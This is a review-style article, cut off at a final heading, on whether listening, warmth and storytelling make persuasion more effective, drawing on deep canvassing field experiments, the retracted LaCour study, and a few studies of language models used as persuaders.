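# Rapport, Empathy and Nonjudgmental Listening in AI Persuasion

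## What it means for listening or warmth to add persuasive force

In psychology and political science, persuasion is a change in someone's attitude brought about by a message or a conversation. An attitude is an evaluation of how far a person is for or against something, such as a vaccine, a candidate or an immigration policy. *Listening and attitude change* (DeMarree, Chang and colleagues, 2023), a review of the field, points out that most experiments on attitude change have given people fixed messages to read or watch rather than conversations. In a conversation, a persuader can also ask questions, pay attention to the answers, and be kind. Campaigners have built methods on this, including deep canvassing, in which a canvasser listens without judging and exchanges personal stories with a voter. Anyone can now instruct a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to attempt the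 same with thousands of people at once.

Suppose two persuaders make the same case for a policy. One simply states it, while the other first asks what the person thinks, listens to the answer, and then makes the case in a friendly way. Many scholars and campaigners assume the second persuader changes more minds, but few experiments have tested this, and such a test is harder to design than it looks.

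### Manner and content

Nonjudgmental listening, which psychologists also call high-quality listening, is a behaviour that *Listening to Understand* (Itzchakov, Weinstein and colleagues, 2024) divides into attention, comprehension and a positive intention towards the speaker. Good listeners show attention through eye contact and small signals such as nodding, comprehension through accurate paraphrase and apt follow-up questions, and good intention through a warm tone and encouraging words. They can do all of this without agreeing with the speaker. In a typed chat, a language model cannot nod or make eye contact, so it can show that it is listening only through its questions, paraphrases and wording.

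Perceived understanding is how far a speaker reports feeling heard. *Feeling heard* (Roos, Postmes and Koudenburg, 2023) divides this experience into five parts: having a voice, receiving attention, receiving empathy, being respected and sharing common ground. A speaker may feel understood by someone who wasn't paying attention. *Harmony in Political Discourse* (Itzchakov, Navon and colleagues, 2025) summarises research suggesting that the perception, accurate or not, matters most for how a conversation turns out. Researchers can therefore study perceived understanding in conversations with a language model without first settling whether the model understands anything.

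Warmth is friendliness and care in how something is said. Psychologists usually contrast it with competence, the other main dimension on which people judge one another. *Empathy AI in healthcare* (2025) distinguishes cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what another person feels, from affective empathy, which is feeling some of it oneself. A persuader can write a sympathetic sentence without either kind. Rapport exists between two parties. Vogeley, Wünsche and Jording (2026) describe it in *The social self* as resting on mutual attentiveness, an exchange of positive signals and coordinated nonverbal behaviour, much of which has no obvious counterpart in text.

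Listening and warmth are part of a persuader's manner, while arguments and stories are content. The distinction is real, but content can also affect how warm a persuader seems, and stories blur the line most. In *Narrative warmth and quantitative competence* (Clark, Green and Simons, 2019), students read about a man who recommended a bank using either satisfaction figures or a story about a friend's mortgage. They rated the storyteller slightly warmer (3.80 against 3.70 on a five-point scale) and less competent (3.38 against 3.65), though his tone and manners were the same in both versions. Stories also lower resistance by themselves, because the audience feels less like the target of a message. *Stories in Action* (2023) cites a meta-analysis in which narratives reduced counterarguing more than other kinds of persuasion did. So when a canvasser listens, tells a story and meets little resistance,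 the story alone could explain the low resistance and part of the canvasser's perceived warmth.

### Why listening might help, and why it might not

Researchers have proposed that listening could aid persuasion by making people less defensive, getting them to think more about the message, or improving their opinion of the persuader. *Listen for a change* (Santoro, Broockman and colleagues, 2025), a field experiment designed to separate listening from storytelling, lists all three.

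The argument from defensiveness is that people tend to hold their views more firmly when they feel threatened. A challenge to someone's view may seem to threaten their standing, their self-respect or their freedom to make up their own mind. A listener who plainly does not judge them removes some of that threat, so they can admit doubts or conflicting views without losing face.

The elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in 1986, helps explain the other two routes. "Elaboration" is their word for mental effort spent on a message. When people have the motivation and ability to think, they weigh the arguments (the central route), and the attitudes they form tend to last. When they lack either, they rely on cues such as whether they like the speaker (the peripheral route), and the change is usually weaker and shorter-lived. Listening could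 work centrally, by getting people to reflect on the subject, or peripherally, by making the persuader likeable. Itzchakov and colleagues favour the central route. They note that in earlier experiments speakers' attitudes changed even though the listener had expressed no opinion, so speakers who liked the listener had no position to move towards. More thought can also work against the persuader, because people who think harder about a weak argument find more wrong with it.

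There is decent evidence that listening affects attitudes. In the four experiments of *Listening to Understand*, people who were listened to better during a disagreement reflected less defensively and ended up with less extreme views. This softening is different from persuasion toward one position. If an opponent of some policy moves from 10 to 20 on a 100-point scale and a supporter moves from 90 to 80, both have softened but the average is unchanged. Good listening also doesn't reliably soften views. In the three experiments of *Harmony in Political Discourse*, in which Americans recalled or imagined talking to someone from the other party, good listening made people more open but didn't change their political attitudes. That result is weaker evidence than a null result from live conversations would be, because recalled and imagined conversations are a poor substitute for real ones. Openness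 and respect are also separate outcomes from persuasion. People can respect someone without agreeing with them, a distinction that *Personal experiences bridge moral and political divides better than facts* (2021) makes.

A larger gap in this evidence, as DeMarree and colleagues observe, is that studies which vary listening alone have typically included no attempt to persuade, while studies of persuasive conversation have mixed listening with many other elements. They call for experiments that vary listening both with and without a persuasion attempt, and they give a reason to expect different results. Attentive questions that look like interest when a friend asks them may look like a tactic when the person asking wants a vote or a sale, and may raise defences instead of lowering them.

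Listening also takes time, so in a conversation of fixed length, a persuader who spends more of it asking and paraphrasing has less left to make the case. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had the language model GPT-4 try to change Americans' views on immigration and on schools. In one of their four approaches, the model conducted a motivational interview, a counselling technique that draws out a person's own reasons for change, and supplied no new information or arguments. The researchers had predicted that this approach would persuade most, but it was often the weakest, and on immigration it had no clear effect. Because it added listening and removed arguments at the same time, the result is better evidence about the effect of removing arguments than about the effect of listening to someone before making them.

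Listening respectfully can also look like agreement. Zhiying Ren and Rebecca Schaumberg of the University of Pennsylvania ran a long series of studies on how people judge those who listen to them. *Disagreement is often mistaken for bad listening* (Young, 2024) describes one in which listeners showed respect and interest and explained in general terms why they disagreed. Speakers credited them with listening well, but also took the respect as a sign of partial agreement. A canvasser who nods along to someone's objections to immigration may leave that person thinking the objections are sound.

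### What an experiment has to compare

These considerations conflict, and only measurement can show which is stronger. Researchers randomly assign people to different conversations so that the groups start out alike on average in age, politics, temperament and everything else. If the groups then differ by more than chance would produce, the difference must come from the conversation. One group has a control conversation, similar to the persuasive one in length and format but without the attempt to persuade. Without this control, a researcher could mistake the effect of the evening news, or of answering the same question twice, for persuasion.

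The persuasive effect is then the difference in average attitude between the persuasion group and the control group. Researchers often state it in percentage points, after converting the attitude scale to run from 0 to 100. Argyle and colleagues found shifts of about 0.05 to 0.08 on a scale two units wide, which is 2.5 to 4 percentage points. An average effect of four points could mean that everybody shifted by four points, or that one person in ten shifted by forty and the rest did not shift. When the outcome is a share, such as the proportion who would sign a petition, four points means four more people in every hundred. To compare studies that used different scales, researchers commonly use the standardised effect, *d*, which is the difference divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points,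 a four-point effect is a *d* of 4/25, or 0.16.

Imagine an experiment on a proposed congestion charge, a fee for driving into a city centre. Two thousand participants each talk to a canvasser. For each conversation, researchers randomly decide whether the canvasser argues for the charge and, separately, whether the canvasser listens nonjudgmentally. This gives four groups of 500, a two-by-two design. Afterwards, the participants rate their support for the charge from 0 to 100. Here are three possible sets of group averages.

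| Invented result | No case, no listening | Case, no listening | No case, listening | Case and listening | Main effect of listening | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect only | 50 | 54 | 53 | 57 | 3 | 0 |
| Interaction | 50 | 54 | 50 | 57 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Null | 50 | 54 | 50 | 54 | 0 | 0 |

The main effect of listening is the average difference it makes across the conversations with and without the case. In the top row it is three points. People who felt heard warmed to the charge a little whether or not anyone argued for it, perhaps because most of them began as opponents and softened. The case adds four points with listening (57 − 53) and four without (54 − 50). In the middle row the case adds seven points with listening and four without, and the three-point difference between these effects is the interaction. In the bottom row listening changes nothing. The interaction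 could also be negative. If the listeners who made the case had reached only 52 in the bottom row, listening would have reduced the case's effect from four points to two.

Only the interaction between listening and making the case shows whether listening adds force to the case. In the top row, the canvassers who listened and argued finished three points ahead of those who only argued, which might satisfy a campaign manager. But those three points come from being listened to, and listening did not make the case more persuasive. Many experiments run only the two conversations in which someone makes the case, one with listening and one without. The results would be 57 and 54 in both the top and middle rows, so these experiments could not distinguish between the two.

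Interactions are hard to measure. In a balanced design, the estimate of an interaction has twice the standard error (the typical size of a chance miss) of the estimate of a main effect, as the statistician Andrew Gelman explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). Halving that error takes four times as many people, and if the interaction is also half the size of the main effect, it takes four times as many again, or sixteen times as many in total. In the congestion-charge experiment, with a standard deviation of 25, the standard error of the interaction is about 2.2 points. An estimate of zero would be compatible with a true interaction anywhere from roughly −4.4 to +4.4 points, which includes a listening bonus as large as the whole effect of the case. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true interaction of three points, the researchers would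 need about 8,700 people instead of 2,000, or fewer if they also measured attitudes beforehand and used those answers to reduce the noise.

A statistically significant effect with listening and a nonsignificant one without it do not establish that listening adds persuasive force. Suppose the case moves people by four points with listening, which is significant, and by three points without, which is not. The estimated difference is one point, with a standard error of 2.2, so there is no evidence of a difference. Concluding that the case works only when someone listens would be a mistake, one that Data Colada, a blog on research methods, lists among the likely reasons so many studies of interactions appear to have worked.

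### Why ratings of the partner cannot settle it

People who say after a conversation that the persuader was warm and that they felt well understood have often changed their minds more than people who give lower ratings. This correlation is easy to measure, but it proves very little about whether warmth or listening added persuasive force.

Suppose a brisk canvasser makes the same case to a thousand people and listens to none of them. Two hundred are persuaded and, because they now agree with the canvasser, rate the canvasser 8 out of 10 for understanding. The other eight hundred don't change their minds and give a 6. Feeling understood would then predict persuasion almost perfectly, even though the canvasser's manner never varied, because persuasion caused the higher ratings.

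*Disagreement Gets Mistaken for Bad Listening* (2024) reports 11 studies, with 3,396 adults, in which speakers consistently rated listeners who disagreed with them as worse listeners. Ren and Schaumberg held the listening constant or varied it separately from agreement, and they revealed whether the listener agreed only after the conversation. The effect remained after they controlled for how likeable speakers found the listeners. Young describes a version in which reviewers who agreed but had plainly paid little attention were rated as better listeners than attentive reviewers who disagreed. When a canvasser wins someone over, we should therefore expect that person to rate the canvasser's listening more highly simply because they now agree.

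Factors other than agreement also distort the ratings. Easy-going people may both like their partner and yield to an argument, with neither causing the other. A good story can also make its teller seem warmer, as the bank example showed.

Statistical adjustment does not fix the comparison. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) show in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* that controlling for something the treatment may have affected, or selecting people by it, distorts the estimate of the treatment's effect. Suppose a researcher looks only at people who rated their canvasser highly. That group would include nearly everyone the canvasser listened to, but the others in it would mainly be people who like everybody. Random assignment made the two original groups alike, and this selection makes them different.

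The ratings are useful as a manipulation check, which tests whether people noticed the difference in the canvassers' behaviour. They did if people assigned to a listening canvasser rate their partner as a better listener, on average, than people assigned to a canvasser who does not listen. Without this check, a study that finds no effect of listening on attitudes is hard to interpret. Researchers can ask other questions before the conversation, such as how much a person generally wants to be heard, although Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*, warn that asking early may itself change how people respond to what follows. People cannot rate a partner they have not yet met, so to study the partner's warmth and listening, researchers have to vary the behaviour itself and assign it at random.

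## Doorstep deep canvassing and the dispute over its evidence

In November 2008 California's voters passed Proposition 8, which banned same-sex marriage in the state. Scientific American reported that the Los Angeles LGBT Center developed deep canvassing after that defeat, when its staff began talking to people who had voted for the ban. Steve Deline, one of the first canvassers, recalls in Future of Good's *Deep canvassing* that they started with no name for the method and no real strategy. Within a few years they had settled on asking questions, withholding judgment, sharing their own experiences and asking for the voter's. In 2012 they spent four months training 14,000 volunteers in Minnesota for a vote on marriage, which their side won.

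Dave Fleischer founded the Center's Leadership LAB, which ran the canvasses. He told The Assembly, a North Carolina news site, that voters remembered only that the canvassers were nice and what they themselves had said. This is consistent with the idea that warmth and listening persuade voters, but it doesn't prove it, because people can forget an argument that changed their mind.

### What happens in the conversation

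According to the *Deep Canvassing Primer*, a guide for campaigners, an ordinary canvass usually takes less than two minutes, and the canvasser does most of the talking. A deep canvass takes about ten minutes, and the voter talks more. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman have run most of the experiments on the method. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) sets out the steps of a canvass about unauthorised immigrants.

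The canvasser knocks unannounced, confirms who has answered, and asks what the voter thinks of a policy, often as a number on a scale up to 10, and what considerations they see on each side. In the narrative exchange that follows, the canvasser tells a story about an immigrant they know, or about themselves if they are one, and asks about the voter's own experience with immigrants. Then the canvasser asks about a time when someone showed the voter compassion when they really needed it. Trainers told canvassers to concentrate on this question.

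The canvasser shows interest throughout and does not criticise anything the voter says, including hostile remarks about immigrants. The canvasser also asks follow-up questions to help the voter work out what the stories imply. Ideally, someone who opposes legal status for immigrants remembers a neighbour who helped them through a bad year, and then says aloud that an immigrant family might need the same help. Psychologists call this self-persuasion. The canvasser then corrects common misconceptions and gives their own reasons for supporting the policy. Finally, the canvasser asks whether the conversation has changed the voter's view, and why, and in many campaigns asks for the number again.

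A deep canvass includes facts and arguments as well as listening and stories, and its last question prompts voters to describe any change of mind. An experiment that tests all of these together cannot show which ones matter.

### The fabricated study of 2014

In December 2014 the journal *Science* published *When contact changes minds*, by Michael LaCour, a graduate student at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Donald Green, a political scientist at Columbia University. The abstract, quoted by Healy (2015) in *Fake Science, Real Consequences*, describes a randomised trial in which 22 gay and 19 straight canvassers talked to 972 voters about same-sex marriage. LaCour and Green reported that both groups of canvassers changed minds at first, but that only the gay canvassers' effects persisted in surveys up to nine months later and spread to other people in the household. If that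 were true, a good conversation would not produce lasting change unless the canvasser was gay. Ireland's Yes campaign said the study had provided a template for its work in the 2015 referendum on same-sex marriage.

Broockman and Kalla, then graduate students at Berkeley, admired the study and planned to extend it. *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)* (Broockman, Kalla and Aronow, 2015) gives a day-by-day account of what followed. On 6 May 2015 Broockman and Kalla launched a pilot, and noticeably fewer people responded to their survey than LaCour had reported for his. On 15 May they contacted the firm they believed had run his survey to ask how it had got so many responses. The firm had never heard of the project or of the employee they asked for, and said it could not have done much of the work. Broockman and Kalla went back to LaCour's data, and the next day asked Peter Aronow, a Yale political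 scientist with expertise in statistics, to help.

The main measure in the data was a feeling thermometer, on which people rate from 0 to 100 how warmly they feel towards a group. Real answers are erratic. People forget the number they gave last time, many settle on 50, and a few swing widely. In LaCour's first survey, the answers bunched at 50. In the later surveys they no longer did, and the changes in people's answers followed a perfect bell curve, with no real exceptions among thousands of people. The starting answers, supposedly from Los Angeles County, were also statistically indistinguishable from those in a 2012 national survey. Broockman and colleagues did not consider any one of these oddities conclusive, but they showed that copying the national survey and adding random noise could reproduce nearly all of them.

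They sent Green their report on 17 May. Two days later he asked *Science* to retract the paper, and the journal did so on 28 May, without LaCour's agreement. The retraction notice, quoted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, cited the statistical irregularities, the authors' failure to produce the original data, and false statements about sponsors and payments to participants. LaCour admitted the false statements, which included a claim to $793,000 in research grants. *The Unraveling of Michael LaCour* (Bartlett, 2015) reports that there were no grants. But he denied deliberately falsifying the data, and argued that his critics had compared it with the wrong question from the national survey.

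### The Miami experiment

A claim supported by fabricated data may still be true. Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably reducing transphobia*, reported a real test of the method in Miami, where the county had recently banned discrimination against transgender people. The Los Angeles LGBT Center and SAVE, a local LGBT organisation, feared a backlash and sent 56 canvassers to talk to voters.

Before any canvassing, Broockman and Kalla mailed 68,378 registered voters an invitation to an online opinion survey with no visible link to the canvass. They randomly assigned the 1,825 people who completed the survey to a deep canvass or a placebo conversation about recycling. Canvassers reach only some of the people on their list, and people who open the door to strangers may differ from people who do not. Because canvassers knocked on doors for both conversations, the researchers could limit the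 comparison to people in each group who opened the door. They invited these 501 people to four more surveys over the next three months.

In the deep canvass, canvassers asked voters about a time when others had judged them for being different, and encouraged them to see a parallel with transgender people's lives. They also explained the word "transgender" and showed a video with arguments on both sides. Afterwards, these voters rated transgender people about 10 points higher on the feeling thermometer than the placebo group did. By comparison, Americans' average rating of gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The deep-canvassed voters were also more accepting on an index of several questions in every survey up to three months later, and the effect appeared among both registered Democrats and Republicans.

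The evidence on policy is weaker. In the first two surveys, the groups did not differ in their support for the anti-discrimination law. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the placebo group did not know the word "transgender", so they included a definition from the third survey on. The groups then differed by 0.36 points on a scale from −3 to +3. Broockman and Kalla registered their reasoning before running the third survey, which makes it more credible than an explanation invented afterwards. The difference persisted after voters watched an advertisement attacking such laws, and at three months, but both results were significant only on a one-tailed test, which is easier to pass because it counts effects in only one direction.

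The Miami results agree with LaCour and Green's broadest claim, that one conversation can change attitudes towards a stigmatised group for months. They do not support the claim that the canvasser's identity decides whether the change lasts, because transgender and non-transgender canvassers both produced lasting effects. Only 15 of the canvassers were transgender, so the experiment could have missed a modest advantage for either group, but LaCour and Green had described a large difference, with effects that lasted for one kind of canvasser and vanished for the other. Broockman and Kalla did not test opinions on same-sex marriage, the spread of attitudes within households, or effects after nine months, so their study does not support LaCour and Green's claims about these.

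### Keeping the arguments and dropping the stories

If the canvasser's identity matters little, something in the conversation must be changing minds. Kalla and Broockman ran three more experiments with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters in seven places. In the first, they removed part of the conversation.

That experiment took place in central Tennessee and in Fresno and Orange County, California, shortly before the 2018 midterm elections, while President Trump was campaigning against unauthorised immigration. The researchers randomly assigned voters to one of three conversations. The full version followed the steps described above. The abbreviated version kept the factual corrections and arguments but left out the narrative exchange. The placebo was a one-minute chat about an unrelated subject. Canvassers reached 2,374 people.

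Across three surveys, the last about four and a half months after the conversation, the full version shifted an index of policy views and prejudice by an average of *d* = 0.08. The abbreviated version shifted it by 0.02, which could easily be chance. The difference between the two versions (0.06) was statistically significant. In the final survey, the full version still had a clear advantage on policy (0.07), but its advantage on prejudice was smaller and no longer significant (0.03).

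This is good evidence that the narrative exchange, as these canvassers practised it, makes a conversation more persuasive than arguments alone. It is much weaker evidence about listening, because leaving out the exchange removed the canvasser's and voter's stories as well as the nonjudgmental attention that went with them. It also cut the average conversation from 11 minutes to 5. Kalla and Broockman reasonably argue that anything they used to fill the time would have added content of its own, but this does not help to separate the effect of listening from that of the stories. Separating them would require some canvassers to tell the same stories without listening attentively, a comparison that Santoro, Broockman and colleagues later made.

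In the second experiment, in 2016, canvassers in Atlanta, Cleveland, Jacksonville and Scottsdale talked to voters about transgender people. Some were supposed to exchange personal stories with the voter and also show a video of a transgender woman describing how a restaurant manager tried to make her use the men's toilet. Others only showed and discussed the video. According to the canvassers' records, voters told a story of their own in 69 per cent of the first group's conversations and 12 per cent of the second group's. Each kind of conversation had an average effect of 0.08 across surveys taken one week and one month later.

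Canvassers in a deep canvass spend much of their listening time on the voter's own story, but this result suggests that drawing out that story is not essential. Listening may still matter, because canvassers also discussed the video nonjudgmentally, and the imprecise comparison could have missed a meaningful difference. Later work by the same researchers emphasizes what the story is about. *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice* (Kalla and Broockman 2023) separated three ways of using stories and found support for "perspective-getting", in which a voter hears about the experiences of someone from the group in question. Kalla told Future of Good that stories directly about the issue persuade better than analogies, and that canvassers can use somebody else's story as effectively as their own.

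In the third experiment, canvassers telephoned voters in the same four areas, and the effect was 0.04. The table below gives two estimates for each conversation. One includes everyone who answered the door or phone and confirmed their identity, even if they then declined to talk. The other is the effect on people who got as far as giving their first opinion on the policy.

| Conversation | People reached, including placebo | *d*, everyone reached | *d*, those who began talking | Last survey |
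|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miami, transgender people | 501 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 3 months |
| Immigrants, full | 2,374 (all three versions) | 0.08 | 0.12 | 3–6 months |
| Immigrants, abbreviated | as above | 0.02 | 0.03 | 3–6 months |
| Transgender people, personal stories and video | 1,858 (all three versions) | 0.08 | 0.10 | 1 month |
| Transgender people, video only | as above | 0.08 | 0.10 | 1 month |
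| Transgender people, by phone | 2,637 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 1 month |

### How far the results can be trusted

Even the successful conversations had small effects. With the standard deviation of 25 from the congestion-charge example, a *d* of 0.08 is two points out of 100. In the immigration experiment, among voters who came to the door, the full conversation raised the average share of policies they supported by 2.2 percentage points, but this estimate narrowly missed statistical significance. The share of policies they *strongly* supported rose from 29 to 33 per cent. Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that a campaign would need a very large number of conversations to detectably change public opinion or an election result.

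The later doorstep effects were also half the size of the one in Miami. Kalla and Broockman attribute this to inexperience, because none of their partner organisations had used the method before, whereas the Los Angeles canvassers had years of practice. That is plausible, and they had predicted less favourable conditions. But first results are often too large, partly because journals favour striking findings, and these experiments cannot separate the two explanations.

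The people who took part may also have been unrepresentative. In Miami, fewer than 3 per cent of the people invited completed the first survey, and fewer than 1 per cent also came to the door later. In the three later experiments, the people who answered the final surveys were slightly older, whiter and more politically active than the voters invited. Weighting the results to correct for this generally made the effects a little larger, but weights can correct only for recorded traits, which do not include willingness to answer surveys or chat with strangers. A real campaign also meets only people who open their doors, but it does not require them to have completed an online survey first. Even among the people canvassers reached for the full immigration conversation, about 30 per cent did not finish it.

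Broockman and Kalla ran all four experiments. The Monkey Cage's *How do you soften attitudes about transgender people* (2016) quotes the psychologist Betsy Levy Paluck, who wrote when the Miami results appeared that they "stand alone as a rigorous test" of this kind of intervention. She meant it as praise, but it also meant that nobody else had checked them. There is more reason to trust Broockman and Kalla than most researchers, because they exposed the fraud in their own field, published their data and registered their later analyses in advance. The null result for the abbreviated conversation is also reassuring, because voters who were only trying to please the researchers should have done so after that conversation too. But the experiments share a recruitment method, a survey design and many questions, so a weakness in any of these could affect all four.

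An independent test in Los Angeles County gives partial support. *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes* (Brock-Petroshius and Gilens, 2025) studied conversations about reducing the number of people in jail, half of which explicitly discussed anti-Black racism. Both versions increased support for the policy after one week compared with a placebo, but the effects persisted only to a limited extent after voters saw an opposing message and at six months.

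Earlier accounts of the same experiment differ. *Changing Dominant Carceral Attitudes*, a conference abstract by Brock-Petroshius (2024), reported that only the version that did not discuss racism raised support for reducing the jail population at one week. After two months and a message from the sheriff's department, only the version that discussed racism did. The dissertation behind the project, which has the same title, describes the two versions as about equally effective. The results probably depend on the choice of outcomes and analysis, so the experiment is better evidence for a short-term effect than for a lasting one.

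Kalla and Broockman mention an earlier doorstep experiment on abortion in which the stories did not persuade people, and they doubt that the method would transfer easily to subjects such as climate change, where personal stories are harder to find. There seems to be no published randomised test of doorstep deep canvassing outside the United States. A separate American team, Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues (2026), tested software in place of human canvassers in *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents*.

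### Campaigners' figures and ordinary canvassing

Campaign groups often report much larger effects than these experiments do. Neighbours United, an environmental group in British Columbia, canvassed two small towns, Trail and Cranbrook, about energy policy. It claims a "persuasion rate" of 40.1 per cent in Trail and 37.3 per cent in Cranbrook. Future of Good presented the Trail figure as over 40 per cent of citizens increasing their support for renewable energy. But Neighbours United's *Deep Canvassing and Community Action in British Columbia* shows that the rate covers only people "who could move significantly". Of all the people canvassers spoke to, 22 per cent moved in Trail (264 of 1,181) and 10 per cent moved in Cranbrook (66 people).

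How the group measures change is a bigger problem. Its canvassers ask residents for a rating at the beginning and end of the same conversation, whereas the experimenters asked their questions days or months later, in a survey that appeared unrelated to the canvass. Someone who has spent ten minutes with a friendly stranger may raise their number out of politeness, and without a control group, no one can subtract that effect. A persuasion rate also leaves out anyone who moved in the opposite direction, while the average effect in an experiment includes them.

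Some of the campaigners' figures come from experiments but are easy to misread. People's Action, an American network of campaign groups, used deep canvassing by phone in the 2020 presidential election. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quotes the network's report that the calls cut Donald Trump's vote margin by 3.1 per cent. A voter who switches from Trump to Biden changes the margin by two votes, so this would require fewer than two switches for every hundred people. The report also calls the method 102 times more effective per person than the average presidential persuasion programme. The ratio is so large mainly because the average programme has almost no effect. The same article cites a more ordinary result from a 2022 experiment with Broockman and Kalla, in which agreement that all Americans should be allowed to vote by mail was 4.2 percentage points higher ten days after a deep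 canvass.

Still, the best reply to the complaint that deep canvassing has small effects is that ordinary campaigning is weak. Kalla and Broockman had earlier analysed 49 field experiments on campaign contact, including mail, phone calls and canvassing. Their best estimate of its average effect on whom Americans vote for in general elections was zero. Mother Jones explained that advertising a few months before an election did shift some voters, but the effect wore off by election day. By comparison, even a small change that lasts four months is unusual.

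Critics can object that survey results from Miami may not hold in an election. In *Gay persuasion update* (2016), on his blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, Andrew Gelman expected weaker effects in live politics, where both sides try to persuade. The immigration experiment partly answers this objection, since its effects lasted through an election campaign full of hostile messages about immigrants. But nobody has tested what happens when both sides send canvassers who listen and tell stories.

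The comparison with ordinary campaigning is also loose, because party loyalty ties people more firmly to a candidate than to most policy opinions. The immigration experiment offers a closer comparison. Its abbreviated conversation resembled an ordinary canvass on the same issue, in the same places and during the same election campaign, and it shifted attitudes by 0.02, compared with 0.08 for the full conversation.

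## A field experiment that separated listening from storytelling

In door-to-door canvassing, the full conversation about immigrants had an effect 0.06 standard deviations larger than the abbreviated one. That difference combines the effect of the stories, the effect of nonjudgmental listening, and any extra effect of using them together, because canvassers who skipped the narrative exchange gave up both the stories and most of the listening. The stories alone might account for the whole difference, or they might persuade only people who feel heard, in which case the whole difference would come from the combination. A campaign would train its canvassers differently in these two cases, but canvassing more homes with the same two scripts could not have shown which was true.

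To measure the three effects separately, researchers also need some canvassers who tell the story without listening well and others who listen well without telling the story. Santoro and colleagues added both groups. Two of those colleagues, Broockman and Kalla, had earlier argued for nonjudgmental listening and stories as a single method.

### Four kinds of conversation

In the experiment, 1,485 participants in the United States each spent about ten minutes discussing unauthorised immigration by video with a professional canvasser. The canvassers were confederates, meaning they played a part for the researchers while appearing to be ordinary conversation partners. The Hebrew University of Jerusalem's announcement of the results, *Does Listening Really Change Minds?* (2025), gives the specific policy discussed as in-state tuition, the lower fee that public universities charge residents of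 their own state.

For each conversation, the researchers randomly decided whether the canvasser would tell a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and, separately, whether the canvasser would practise high-quality nonjudgmental listening as the participant explained their opinions. This is the same two-by-two design as in the congestion-charge example, with the story as the persuasive case. The researchers registered their plans in advance and measured attitudes immediately after the conversation and five weeks later.

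The story reduced prejudice and changed attitudes to policy, and these effects were still present after five weeks. When canvassers listened well, participants thought better of them, thought more about what they were discussing and, according to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, were less defensive. Researchers had expected listening to aid persuasion through these three changes, but Santoro and colleagues found that the story was just as effective when the canvasser did not listen well. This counts against the middle row of the congestion-charge table, in which listening made the case more persuasive.

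Participants noticed the difference in listening. Better listening improved their opinion of the persuader, made them think more and made them less defensive, but it is unclear why these changes did not lead to more persuasion. The changes may have been too small to matter. They may also have partly cancelled out, since people who think harder can find more objections, and people who receive respectful attention can take it as a sign that the canvasser half agrees with them.

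Or perhaps listening did not add to the story's effect because stories already reduce counterarguing, which may leave little resistance for a good listener to remove. If so, listening could still help a canvasser who relies on statistics and arguments, which people resist more. Santoro and colleagues combined listening with only one kind of appeal, a story, so their experiment cannot rule this out.

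The result weakens one objection to listening as a campaign technique. DeMarree and colleagues warned that attentive questions may look like a tactic when the person asking them wants something. If most participants had seen the listening that way, they probably would not have thought better of the canvassers for it. But a voter who knows the visitor comes from a campaign may be more suspicious than someone talking to a confederate.

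The experiment also confirms that people can like a persuader more without being any more persuaded. A campaign that judged its canvassers by voters' ratings of them would have wrongly concluded that listening made them more persuasive.

The Hebrew University of Jerusalem suggests that what people say may matter more than how empathetically they say it. That goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because Santoro and colleagues varied how well the canvassers listened, not how warmly they told their stories. A canvasser can listen poorly and still tell a story in a kind voice. Testing whether warmth in the telling matters would require canvassers to tell the same story warmly to some people and coldly to others.

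### Hearing a story and being asked for one

The kinds of story used in a deep canvass differ in how much listening they require of the canvasser. In *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice* (first published online in 2021), Kalla and Broockman distinguish perspective-getting, in which the voter hears someone else's story, from two strategies that draw stories out of the voter. In analogic perspective-taking, the canvasser asks the voter to recall a similar experience. In vicarious perspective-giving, the voter speaks for a member of the group being discussed, for instance by describing what an immigrant they know has been through.

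In both of these, the voter does most of the talking and the canvasser mostly listens. Earlier canvasses had used all three together, but Kalla and Broockman varied them individually in three field studies and a survey experiment. In the field studies, dropping the prompts for the voter's own stories did not weaken the effects, and conversations that used only perspective-getting durably reduced prejudice. The survey experiment also supported perspective-getting.

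This result is surprising because the method's trainers told canvassers to concentrate on the voter's own experience of compassion. It suggests that self-persuasion explains at most part of why the method works. It also means that canvassers can leave out the voter's personal story, which is much of what they would otherwise listen to, without losing the effect. But it does not isolate listening, because a canvasser who never asks for a story can still listen carefully to everything else the voter says.

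Hertel-Fernandez and Porter (2021), in *Analogic Perspective-Taking and Attitudes Toward Political Organizations*, went further and removed the listener. They worked with the Iowa State Education Association, a teachers' union, and surveyed about 4,000 Americans online, with extra respondents from Iowa and nearby states. Some people watched a video in which a union member explained how the union had helped teachers negotiate a fairer contract. Others watched the same woman describe its community work, including a food pantry for children. A fifth group watched an unrelated video.

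Half of those who saw a union video then did a written exercise. After the contract video, for example, they described a time when a supervisor had treated them, a friend or a relative unfairly, then explained how this related to the teacher's experience and what might have been different with a union. People took the exercise seriously, spending an average of two and a half minutes longer on the survey. But they typed their answers into a text box, with no sign that anyone was reading as they wrote.

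Both videos improved opinions of teachers' unions and increased support for collective bargaining, with or without the exercise. Most effects were between 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations. When Hertel-Fernandez and Porter combined all the outcomes, the effect was slightly larger for people who had only watched a video than for people who had also written about themselves. They treat that difference as suggestive, because they had not planned the analysis and it was no longer significant after they adjusted for people's characteristics.

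The experiment shows that a story can change attitudes when nobody is listening. It is weaker evidence about good and bad listeners, because a text box cannot interrupt or disapprove. Hertel-Fernandez and Porter note that people writing in private may have felt as free from judgment as they would with a nonjudgmental canvasser. The effects on policy views were also inconsistent. Some versions increased support for measures that unions oppose, such as requiring unions to get members' permission before spending money on elections. In a second survey, people on average rated that requirement as helpful to unions, so some participants who backed it may have been trying to support the teachers.

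### Listeners who do not argue

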